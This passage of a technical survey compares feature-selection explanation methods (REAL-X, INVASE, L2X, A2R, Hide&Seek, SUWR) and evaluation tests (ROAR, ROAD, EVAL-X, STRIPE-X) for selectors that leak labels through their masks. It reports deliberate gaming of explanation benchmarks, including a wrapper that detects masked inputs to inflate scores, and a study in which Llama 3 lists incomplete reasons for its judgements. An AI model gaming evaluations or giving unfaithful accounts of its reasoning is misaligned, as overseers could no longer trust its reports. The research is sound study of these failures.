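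Training the predictor separately also makes the right selection easier to learn. Showing the first bit lowers the prediction loss by 0.693 and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, whatever the selector does on other inputs. Showing the second bit adds the same penalty without lowering the loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the average update favours the first bit from the start, so training doesn't reward a selector for keeping a leak it begins with. Separate training also protects control-flow features from being left out, because the predictor can no longer infer from the mask which rule applies.

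### Artificial data

Jethani and colleagues tested REAL-X against INVASE, L2X and BASE-X, their name for the jointly trained control that shares REAL-X's optimisation procedure.

In the first test, Jethani and colleagues trained every method for 1,000 epochs on Syn4 to Syn6, in which feature 11 determines which rule applies. For each method, they chose the penalty (or, for L2X, the number of features) that gave the highest accuracy with the method's own predictor. They also scored the selections with an evaluator, another predictor trained on coin-toss masks. Each cell below gives the results for Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, in that order.

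| | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 11 selected (%) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 | 41.1 / 47.2 / 37.6 | 24.3 / 31.2 / 61.5 |
| Relevant features found (%) | 98.4 / 96.7 / 93.5 | 84.7 / 75.6 / 83.5 | 80.6 / 80.4 / 86.3 | 78.5 / 81.1 / 81.0 |
| False discoveries (%) | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 | 1.3 / 3.1 / 1.1 | 22.0 / 20.2 / 19.0 |
| AUROC, own predictor | 0.782 / 0.805 / 0.875 | 0.799 / 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.803 / 0.806 / 0.886 | 0.752 / 0.790 / 0.852 |
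| AUROC, evaluator | 0.774 / 0.804 / 0.873 | 0.762 / 0.773 / 0.867 | 0.740 / 0.783 / 0.868 | 0.742 / 0.771 / 0.848 |

REAL-X selected feature 11 for every input. In Syn6, where every input has five relevant features, BASE-X missed 16.5% of the relevant features, and feature 11 accounts for 14.6 of those 16.5 percentage points. The joint methods mostly found the other relevant features and left out feature 11, as the lemma on control-flow features predicts.

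REAL-X made more false discoveries than BASE-X and INVASE, especially on Syn4. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to its predictor having to work for random selections. Another possible cause is its smaller penalty per feature, which lets in more irrelevant features. The tuning gave REAL-X a $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, against 0.15, 0.125 and 0.2 for BASE-X. The smaller penalty also weakens the incentive to drop feature 11, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of joint training. But the lemma holds for every positive $\lambda$, and a smaller penalty alone is unlikely to raise the selection rate from about 30% to 100%.

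INVASE and BASE-X were at least as accurate as REAL-X when each method used its own predictor, but less accurate under the evaluator. Comparing only the accuracy of the methods' own predictors would have favoured the selections that omit feature 11.

### Digits and chest X-rays

The second test used MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The third used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Jethani and colleagues took 5,600 images labelled either normal or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and used 5,000 for training, 300 for tuning and 300 for testing. The methods selected single pixels in the digits and larger blocks in the X-rays.

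Nobody knows the correct selection for a photograph, so Jethani and colleagues used a different tuning rule here. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping the accuracy of the method's own predictor within 5% of that of a model that received the whole image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Digits, own predictor | Digits, evaluator | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, evaluator |
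|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8 | – | 78.0 | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 | 74.3 | 51.7 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 | 74.3 | 52.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image, but the evaluator reached only 11.4% with the same pixels, about as good as guessing among ten digits. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting very few pixels or none. REAL-X selected pixels along the strokes or in places that distinguish one digit from another. On the X-rays, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, only REAL-X's selections let the evaluator do much better than guessing.

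These figures favour REAL-X for a reason unrelated to leakage. The evaluator is trained in the same way as REAL-X's predictor, so REAL-X's selector has been trained with a near copy of the evaluator. The evaluator and predictor are likely to share weaknesses, including one that comes from training on coin-toss masks. A coin-toss mask over 784 pixels shows 392 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that shows only fifty pixels practically never occurs in training, so the output for it is an extrapolation.

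On the digits, INVASE's mask hardly varied between images, so it can't have carried much information about the digit. Some of INVASE's fall from 93.1% to 50.3% may therefore come from the evaluator performing poorly on this mask. REAL-X lost seven points too, although its predictor and the evaluator are both trained to estimate the same probabilities. Its selector had probably found masks on which its own predictor happened to do well.

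Two radiologists provided a more independent check. For each of 50 test X-rays, they saw the selections of all four methods in random order and ranked the selections by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, with ties allowed. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

Doctors diagnose the condition by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, and REAL-X tended to select the margins of the heart. REAL-X and BASE-X differ by more than a full rank, so better optimisation alone doesn't explain the result. However, only two people judged the selections, for one disease, and they judged them by what a doctor would need, so a selection could satisfy them without containing the pixels that the classifier relies on.

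### The burden on the predictor

Ellinson and colleagues object that REAL-X's predictor has too much to learn, because it must predict well from any subset of features and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The objection is serious for images, which have many more features, but has little force for the artificial datasets. With 11 features there are 2,048 masks, so each occurs about five times per pass through 10,000 examples.

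Changing the mask distribution can help even if the masks stay independent of the data. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) takes its masked predictor from INVASE but trains it on such independent masks. For each example, it draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then hides each feature with probability $u$. This makes every count of visible features equally likely, from none to all. It also hides every feature in an extra 5% of cases and shows every feature in an extra 15%. The predictor still needs time to learn to handle these masks, and the paper doubles the maximum number of training epochs compared with a model for complete inputs.

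### Rationales in text

Researchers who work on text met the same problem under other names, and most of them kept joint training. They call the selected words a rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a predictor together three years before INVASE appeared. Their selector pays for each selected word and for each switch between selected and unselected words:

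$$\Omega(m) = \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. About 1,000 reviews also had labels showing which aspect each sentence discussed, but the selector never received these labels. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for an attention model, which gives each word a weight instead of selecting or hiding it. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%.

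So joint training can give sensible selections. Predicting a rating on a continuous scale may have helped, because it gives the selector more detailed feedback than a yes-or-no label. But the continuity penalty doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the rating in the mask. A ten-word phrase can start at 136 places in a 145-word review, so the starting place alone could convey 136 different ratings. The best predictor still depends on the mask as well as on the words.

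Training the two networks separately doesn't remove this dependence by itself. FRESH, the method proposed in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), picks words by their importance scores and then trains a predictor on the extracted text. The selector is no longer rewarded for encoding the label in its choice of mask, because it isn't trained on the predictor's loss. But the predictor still trains only on masks that depend on the input, so its best output is $p(y \mid x_S, M = m)$. REAL-X avoids this by training its predictor on random masks, which is possible because the networks are trained separately.

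### Checking the words left out

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described the simplest form of the code in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. A selector shows only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. This rationale is short and allows perfect prediction, but it does not explain the label. They noticed that all the useful words remain in the unselected text.

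Their remedy is a second predictor that reads only the unselected words. If $L$ is the loss of the ordinary predictor and $L^c$ that of the second one, the selector pays an extra

$$\max\{0,\; L - L^c + h\}.$$

The selector avoids this penalty only if the unselected words predict the label worse than the selected ones by a margin $h$. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection minimises the combined loss if it is sufficient and compact, and leaves too little information in the unselected words to predict the label as well.

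This does restrict codes, for a reason that takes one more step. The second predictor can tell which words are missing, so it also receives the mask. Its uncertainty about the label can't exceed the uncertainty that remains when only the mask is known. With ideal predictors, meeting the margin therefore implies

$$H(Y \mid M) \;\ge\; H(Y \mid X_S, M) + h.$$

A mask that identifies the label by itself has $H(Y \mid M) = 0$ and fails for any positive $h$, but a code that works only in combination with the selected values can pass. In the earlier tree example, if the selector shows features 1 to 8 and hides feature 11, the hidden features carry no information about the label once the rule is known. They therefore don't improve the second predictor, and the selector is not penalised for the omission. The equality with $p(y \mid x_S)$ can still fail.

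Yu and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews labelled positive or negative for appearance. They also built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then receives that prediction as an extra input, which makes encoding easy. The table shows results when the selector keeps 10% of the words. Precision is the share of selected words that people also marked.

| Selector | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
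|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| The same, with the second predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 |
| Selector that receives a predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 |
| The same, with the second predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 |

With the predicted label, accuracy came within half a point of the 87.6% for full texts, but the selections got much worse. This is the pattern expected from encoding, and the second predictor removed most of it. A test with human readers on a harder version of the task gave similar evidence. Readers who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time for the older method and 58.0% for the new one, where 50% would mean that those words held no useful information.

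### Selectors that get stuck

Joint training can also fail when the selector does not encode the label in its mask. Suppose the selector starts by choosing a poor sentence. The predictor learns to use that sentence and remains bad at the others, so switching to a better one raises the loss. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2021) calls this interlocking and attributes it to the shape of the objective.

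For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selector's probabilities. Joint training fits the best predictor for each selector, so its objective is the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave. The objective therefore bulges upwards between a selector that always picks the first sentence and one that always picks the second, and both ends can be local minima. If training starts near the wrong end, it may stay there.

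Their method, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each word or sentence weighted by the selector's probability for it, so the unselected parts can still influence its output. Only the gradients from this predictor's loss and from a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors update the selector. The ordinary predictor still reads the hard selection and alone makes the final prediction.

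To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance, and then asked for rationales about aroma. After 20 epochs of this pretraining, the ordinary joint method chose the opening sentence for 80.5% of test reviews. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 11.0 out of 100. A2R chose the opening sentence for 41.5% of reviews and scored 46.3. Both methods failed completely when the rationales were about palate instead of aroma.

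In another test they put a comma or a full stop before the first sentence, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. The joint method then selected the opening sentence for 99.9% of the aroma reviews. It still predicted 83.3% of labels correctly, but its F1 score was 3.4, compared with 53.2 for A2R. On unaltered reviews A2R's gains in F1 were smaller. It raised the score from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, with almost no gain for appearance.

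A2R helps training reach a better minimum of the joint objective, but the leaking solutions are minima too. Both of A2R's predictors receive inputs shaped by the selector, so training doesn't force either of them towards $p(y \mid x_S)$. REAL-X removes the original trap more simply, by using a predictor that doesn't adapt to the selector. The selector's loss therefore stays linear in its mask probabilities, and a poor early choice isn't reinforced. A neural selector can still train badly for other reasons.

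### Attacking the predictor

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents A2I, a method that trains a third network, the attacker, to find codes by exploiting them. If the predictor has learned that a full stop in the rationale means "positive", the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews and make the predictor call those positive too. The predictor is trained to output equal probabilities for all classes on whatever the attacker selects, so that a meaningless pattern stops being useful.

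The motivating experiment is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each text, ignoring the label. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same selections. They conclude that the selected words held little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned spurious patterns. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so memorisation could explain the 95%. The second predictor had never trained on fragments, which lowers its score whatever the fragments contain. In the 2019 experiments on appearance, a predictor trained on a random tenth of each review reached 65.7%.

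The results for the method itself are better evidence. Adding A2I to ordinary joint training raised the F1 score in all nine settings on beer reviews, by between 0.9 and 9.0 points. On hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy stayed near 97%, so high accuracy again did not mean good selections. Each text result comes from a single random seed. On one of the two graph datasets, where Liu and colleagues averaged five runs, F1 rose from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5.

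They also report that the attacker succeeded very often against ordinary joint training and only about half of the time against A2I. The second figure is close to the intended result of the training, because A2I trains the predictor to give even odds on the attacker's choices. It doesn't rule out a code that this attacker failed to find.

A2I doesn't restore the equality either, and can move the predictor away from it. Some negative reviews contain positive phrases, which the attacker will select. Training then pushes the predictor's output for such a phrase towards 1 when the selector supplies it and towards 0.5 when the attacker does. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, this output stays at 0.75 or above, which is high enough to classify correctly but can be far too low as a probability.

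### Filling the gaps with random values

A code needs gaps that the predictor can recognise. Ellinson and colleagues remove them in Hide&Seek, a method from 2026 that keeps joint training. The selector gives each feature a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat x_j,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is a random draw from that feature's overall distribution. The predictor doesn't receive the mask. Everything in this formula varies smoothly with $m_j$, so ordinary backpropagation trains both networks and no policy gradient is necessary. The penalty starts at zero and grows with the square of the training time, which lets the networks learn to predict before they have to economise.

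In the two-bit example, this prevents the worst leak. If the selector keeps the second bit for label 1 and nothing for label 0, the predictor receives two random-looking bits either way. It can predict the label no better than chance, so the loss with this selector is $0.693 + \lambda/2$, the same as under REAL-X.

The protection isn't complete. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the filled-in inputs have the same distribution as real ones. For masks of zeros and ones, they rely on drawing the hidden features conditional on the visible ones to ensure this. But a selector that reads the features it hides can still change the distribution. Suppose it keeps the first bit when that bit is 1 and keeps nothing otherwise. The first position then holds a 1 in 75% of the filled-in inputs instead of 50%. A 0 there is always a random filler, yet the predictor learns that it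 always means label 0.

The predictor can't distinguish a real 1 from a filled-in one, so this leak gives a loss of about $0.48 + \lambda/2$, and the correct selection has a lower loss for any $\lambda$ below 0.95. With fixed fill-in values, the leak had the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$.

In practice, Hide&Seek draws each feature independently of the others because conditional draws are hard to make. Ellinson and colleagues argue that a predictor would have to learn the joint distribution of the data before it could identify the fillers, and they found no leakage in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. They also report better selections than earlier methods. But their predictor isn't a substitute for conditional marginalisation, because without the mask it has to give the same output for the same $z$, whichever features are real.

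### Selections that still give something away

REAL-X restores the equality for the predictor, but its masks can still reveal hidden features to a person. Take the dataset in which the label is 1 only when both features are 1, with $\lambda = 0.2$. As calculated earlier, the best selection is the second feature for (1, 0) and either feature for (1, 1). Suppose the selector picks the first feature for (1, 1). Then whenever it selects a first feature equal to 1, the hidden second feature must also be 1. A reader who knows how the selector behaves can be certain that the label is 1, but REAL-X's predictor outputs 0.9, the probability of that label given only that the first feature is 1.

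Oosterhuis and colleagues therefore count REAL-X among the methods that can leak. Their own method, SUWR, is the staged selector described earlier. It makes each choice using only the features it has already shown, and it can't hide a feature after showing it. At each step it also decides at random whether to stop, with a probability that depends on the features shown so far.

With masks of this kind, SUWR can train both networks jointly and the best predictor still outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$ for every mask the selector uses. SUWR also handles control-flow features correctly. In the tree example, the selector must show feature 11 before it can choose between features 1 to 3 and features 9 and 10, so feature 11 becomes part of the selection. Oosterhuis and colleagues report that SUWR overfits less than earlier methods while predicting about as well from few features.

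The guarantee can make SUWR's explanations longer. A selector that reads the whole input can immediately pick the one feature that determines the label, while SUWR may have to reveal several others before it finds that feature, and all of them count towards the explanation's length. SUWR's predictor also trains only on masks that its selector produces, so its output for other subsets is unreliable. REAL-X's predictor trains on all subsets, at least in principle.

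## Testing whether a selection hides the answer in the mask

A selector that encodes the label in its mask can look as good as one that picks informative features when its own predictor is used to evaluate it. Checking a finished selector therefore requires a second model, and the available tests differ mainly in how that model is trained.

### Removing features and retraining

The simplest test is to remove the selected features, run the original classifier on what remains without retraining it, and treat a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the selection was good. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this can be very misleading. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a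 new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the original model, not because information was lost.

Their own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50%, with the average colour.
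3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets. They replaced the top-ranked pixels and trained five networks on each altered dataset. Several popular rankings, based on how strongly the output responds to small changes in each pixel, did no better than random ones. The researchers also tried keep and retrain, which preserves the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others, but it hardly distinguished the methods.

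Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it also lets the new model learn from the selector's masks, which is how codes arise in joint training. In the earlier example with two fair bits, the label equals the first bit, and a leaking selector shows the second bit for label 1 and nothing for label 0. Under keep and retrain, the new model learns to infer the label from whether the second bit is shown. It then predicts perfectly, so the leaking selector gets the highest possible score.

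In ROAR, a mask that reveals the answer can instead lower the score of a good explanation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation marks the object, so ROAR removes it. The retrained classifier can still tell the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation gets a bad score.

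They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let $X'$ be the altered image, $M$ the mask and $Y$ the label. Then

$$I(X';Y) = I(Y;X' \mid M) + I(Y;M) - I(Y;M \mid X').$$

The left-hand side, the mutual information between the altered image and the label, limits how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term offsets the second, but is zero if the mask can be read off the altered image, for example when removed pixels get a colour that never occurs otherwise.

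Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds noise, which makes the mask hard to recover. They found that this also makes retraining unnecessary and saves up to 99% of the computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to the standard deletion tests because those tests can leak information through the shape of the removed region.

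Hiding the mask doesn't remove every distortion. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, updated 2026) blurred importance maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A blurred map removes connected regions, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71.0% when a random half of the pixels was removed and 28.2% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal depended on the model, so a good score can simply reflect the shape of what was removed.

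### An evaluator that never sees the selector's masks

The evaluator that Jethani and colleagues used to compare REAL-X with the joint methods is itself a general test, called EVAL-X. It trains once, on coin-toss masks, and so has no chance to learn any selector's code. To test a selector, one runs it on held-out inputs, hides everything it didn't select and gives the result to EVAL-X. If $S(x)$ is the set of features selected for input $x$, an ideal evaluator gives the score

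$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X_{S(X)})\big],$$

where higher is better. One evaluator serves every method on the same data, while ROAR needs new models for each method and each share of removed features.

A large gap between the accuracy of a method's own predictor and the accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections suggests that the method is hiding the answer in the mask. L2X shows such a gap on handwritten digits.

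### A definition of encoding

Jethani and colleagues described encoding without defining it in general. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a statistical condition. Let $m(x)$ be the mask that the selector picks for input $x$, and let $S$ be the features that a particular mask $m$ keeps. The selector encodes if, with positive probability, it produces a mask $m$ and values $x_S$ for which

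$$Y \;\not\perp\; \mathbb{1}[m(X) = m] \;\big|\; X_S = x_S.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[m(X)=m]$ is 1 if the selector picks the feature set $m$ and 0 otherwise. In words, someone who already knows the values of these features would learn more about the label from hearing that the selector picked exactly them. Oosterhuis and colleagues call this failure of conditional independence label leakage.

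Puli and colleagues prove that encoding occurs only if the visible values leave it uncertain whether the selector would pick this mask, and resolving that uncertainty would change the label's probabilities. A selector that always shows the same features never encodes, because there is no uncertainty to resolve. A selector that chooses between features according to irrelevant noise doesn't encode either, because its choice gives no information about the label.

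In one of their examples, a selector reads a patient's full record and shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if a common cold is likely. Neither feature bears on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient from which one is shown, as accurately as from the full record.

Encoding is harder to spot when the selector shows only relevant features. Suppose the input is three fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and copies $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$, so $c$ is a control-flow feature. The selector always shows just the bit that the label copies. Given only that $a = 1$, the probability of label 1 is 0.7, because the label copies $a$ only half the time. If we also know that the selector showed $a$, then $c$ must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. The selector therefore encodes $c$ in its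 choice of which bit to show.

### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues say that a test detects encoding weakly if no encoding selector can reach the best possible score, and strongly if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one. Weak detection is enough for someone who can reach the best possible score, but comparing two imperfect selectors requires strong detection.

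The three-bit example shows the difference. The table assumes ideal models that can also see which bits are hidden.

| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR accuracy (lower is better) | Keep-and-retrain accuracy (higher is better) | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the bit that the label copies | No | 50% | 90% | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that the label copies | Yes | 50% | 90% | −0.44 |
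| Always $a$ | No | 70% | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | 70% | 50% | −0.69 |

ROAR fails even the weak standard. Once it removes the copied bit, $c$ and the other bit together carry no information about the label, so the encoding selector ties for the best score. Keep and retrain has the same problem.

EVAL-X is a weak detector of encoding. A selector's shortfall from the best possible score is the average divergence between $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid x_S)$. This shortfall is zero only if the selected values give the same probabilities as the full input, in which case the mask adds no information about $y$. But EVAL-X isn't a strong detector, because it ranks the encoding selector above both selectors that always show a single fixed bit.

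Using a log-likelihood as the score also matters. When the encoding selector shows $a = 1$, EVAL-X gives label 1 a probability of 0.7 and predicts it. That prediction is right 90% of the time, as often as a prediction from all three bits, so a test based only on EVAL-X's accuracy would not detect the encoding.

The guarantee at the optimum is of little use if the selector can't show enough features to reach it, and people usually select features in order to show few. Puli and colleagues prove that no selector that shows at most one bit scores higher than the encoding one. This is a problem for REAL-X, which maximises essentially this score minus a penalty. Showing $c$ as well improves the score by about 0.12, so with any $\lambda$ between 0.12 and 0.25, leaving out the control-flow feature is optimal for REAL-X too. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature, its selections matched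 the encoding rule on at least 80% of their simulated inputs. In the earlier benchmarks, where REAL-X had a perfect record on feature 11, the penalties were small and there was no such limit.

### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a measure of encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X_{S(X)})\big] - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\Big[I\big(Y;\,\mathbb{1}[m(X)=m] \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big)\Big].$$

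The average in $\phi$ runs over the masks and values that the selector produces, and $\phi$ is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. For the encoding selector in the table, $\phi$ is about 0.10. With $\alpha = 20$, the value the paper uses in all its experiments, that selector's score drops from −0.44 to −2.48, far below the others.

A non-encoding selector can't score below $-H(Y)$, the score for predicting the label from no features at all. For a balanced yes-or-no label this is −0.69, so a lower score reveals encoding if the estimates are right. Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding selector and any non-encoding one, a large enough $\alpha$ gives the non-encoding one the higher score. But the $\alpha$ needed grows as the leak gets smaller, so no single value works for every leak. With $\alpha = 20$, for example, a selector whose EVAL-X score is −0.40 still scores above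 −0.69 if $\phi$ is below about 0.014.

To estimate $\phi$, one trains another model to predict whether the selector would pick a given mask, first from the visible values alone and then from those values and the label. The more the label improves the prediction, the more the selector encodes. Any error in this estimate is multiplied by $\alpha$.

To test on images, Puli and colleagues built pictures from two coloured patches and two photographs, each photograph showing a cat or a dog. The colour of one patch determined which photograph set the label. ROAR's score here is the retrained model's loss, so higher is better in every column.

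| What the selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that sets the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the photograph that sets the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

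Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding selectors below both of the other selectors. The two scores in the first row should be identical, but an estimation error of 0.002 in $\phi$ made them differ by 0.04. On these images, REAL-X, limited to one patch, always chose the photograph that set the label and never showed the colour.

The score also works for explanations that don't come from a selector network. Puli and colleagues wrote short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for a film. A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to judge the sentiment about the film and list all the words it had based its choice on. The explanations scored −2.78, well below the limit of −0.69. For more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out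 the second sentence, which is needed to tell which adjective applies to the film.

Puli and colleagues designed the data for all these tests around a known control-flow feature. With ordinary photographs or patient records, nobody would know in advance which selections encode, and $\phi$ would be harder to estimate and check.

### Explanations computed from the known label

The INVASE selector does not take the label as input. Many popular importance methods, including LIME and SHAP, produce a separate explanation for each class, so the user must choose a class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show that choosing the true class leaks the label in a way that even a perfect evaluator rewards.

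Suppose half of the patients in a clinic are ill, and two tests each give the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. If one test is positive and the other negative, the probability of illness is 0.5. For these patients, a selection method with access to the label can show only the positive test if the patient is ill and only the negative test if not. Given that single test, EVAL-X correctly assigns a probability of 0.8 to the true label every time, so one test seems to predict better than two.

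Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that a method can beat the full set of features in this way on average only by using the true label. Explaining the predicted class instead removes the average advantage, but it can still make that class look too likely for a particular person. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, but the chance may seem to be 80% if the explanation leaves out "denies" from a note that the patient denies chest pain.

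They tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries, revealing the top-ranked features step by step to an evaluator trained on random masks. When the seven class-based methods received the true label, many scored higher with a subset of the features than with the full set, on all three datasets. An imperfect evaluator could produce the same pattern, but two methods that ignore the label, and so can't beat the full set in theory, exceeded it by much less. This suggests that leakage caused most of the excess.

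No approach was consistently best when the predicted class replaced the true one. REAL-X had the best score on the heart recordings, barely ahead of a class-based method, and the second-worst on the retinal photographs. It failed to train on the discharge summaries with any of five penalties.

### Raising the score without a better explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to get good EVAL-X scores from explanations that were no better. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They built explanations for a film-review classifier that was 92.5% accurate, using nothing about the classifier except its predicted label.

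Their first method counts how often each word occurs in positive and negative training reviews. For a new review, it shows the words most typical of the predicted label. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 77.6% with five words, 83.7% with ten and 91.7% with fifty. Hsia and colleagues took a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so the method narrowly passed with ten words and failed with five.

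The second method queries EVAL-X directly and selects any word that makes it output the predicted label. One word is enough for EVAL-X's accuracy to equal the classifier's. Hsia and colleagues also tried this without access to EVAL-X. They trained four copies of it and used their votes instead. The real EVAL-X's accuracy was then 80% to 84% for explanations of up to fifty words, and 91% for explanations of a hundred. The test set had only 200 reviews, so differences of a few points mean little.

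Tests that run the explained model on masked text are even easier to game. ERASER, a benchmark for text explanations, measures the model's confidence when it receives only the selected words and when it receives only the rest. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a classifier in a second network that detects masked inputs and outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. The wrapper didn't change predictions on normal reviews, but it raised the combined score of randomly chosen words from −0.05 to 0.77, above the 0.37 that LIME scored without the wrapper.

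The wrapper does not affect EVAL-X, which is a separate model, but a selector can still exploit EVAL-X's own errors. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that wrongly predicts label 1 with certainty when it sees one noise feature and label 0 when it sees another. A selector that reveals the noise feature matching each input's label gets a perfect score. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for a selector trained with a near copy of the evaluator, as REAL-X's was.

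Defenders of EVAL-X can answer that words typical of positive reviews are real evidence that a review is positive, unlike a comma that stands for one label and a full stop that stands for the other. These words do predict the label, which is what EVAL-X measures, and it was never meant to show whether the classifier relied on them. This reply is adequate for someone who wants to learn about the data, but not for someone who wants to explain a particular classifier.

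They can also point out that Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, while the guarantee applies only to the log-likelihood at its maximum. STRIPE-X goes further by penalising a choice of words that depends on hidden parts of the text through the predicted label. The image table above includes a selection of this kind, whose score fell from −0.41 to −1.30.

Hsia and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they were merely cheating. They argue that benchmarks are meant to be optimised, and that lowering the error on ImageNet required real advances in computer vision. STRIPE-X has not yet been shown to meet that standard. Its measure of encoding also comes from trained networks, and Puli and colleagues leave training a selector to maximise it for future work.

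## How closely trained models match conditional marginalisation

EVAL-X, REAL-X and surrogates all depend on a masked predictor whose outputs equal conditional marginalisation. The proof guarantees this equality only for a perfectly fitted model. Real networks only approximate it, and the error can differ greatly between subsets of features.

The training loss gives one measure of the average miss. Let $g$ be a surrogate for an existing model $f$, and let $v(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the value it should output. Adding up the earlier squared-error decomposition over all masks gives

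$$\text{loss of } g \;-\; \text{lowest possible loss} \;=\; \sum_m p(m)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X_S) - v(X_S))^2\big].$$

Frye and colleagues' surrogate for the drug survey had a loss of 0.0441, compared with a minimum of 0.0436. The excess loss of 0.0005 corresponds to a typical output error of about 0.02. But a surrogate that was exact on 99% of the masks and wrong by 0.2 on the rest would have an even smaller excess loss, 0.0004. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate is accurate on masks that are rare in training.

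### One model for every subset

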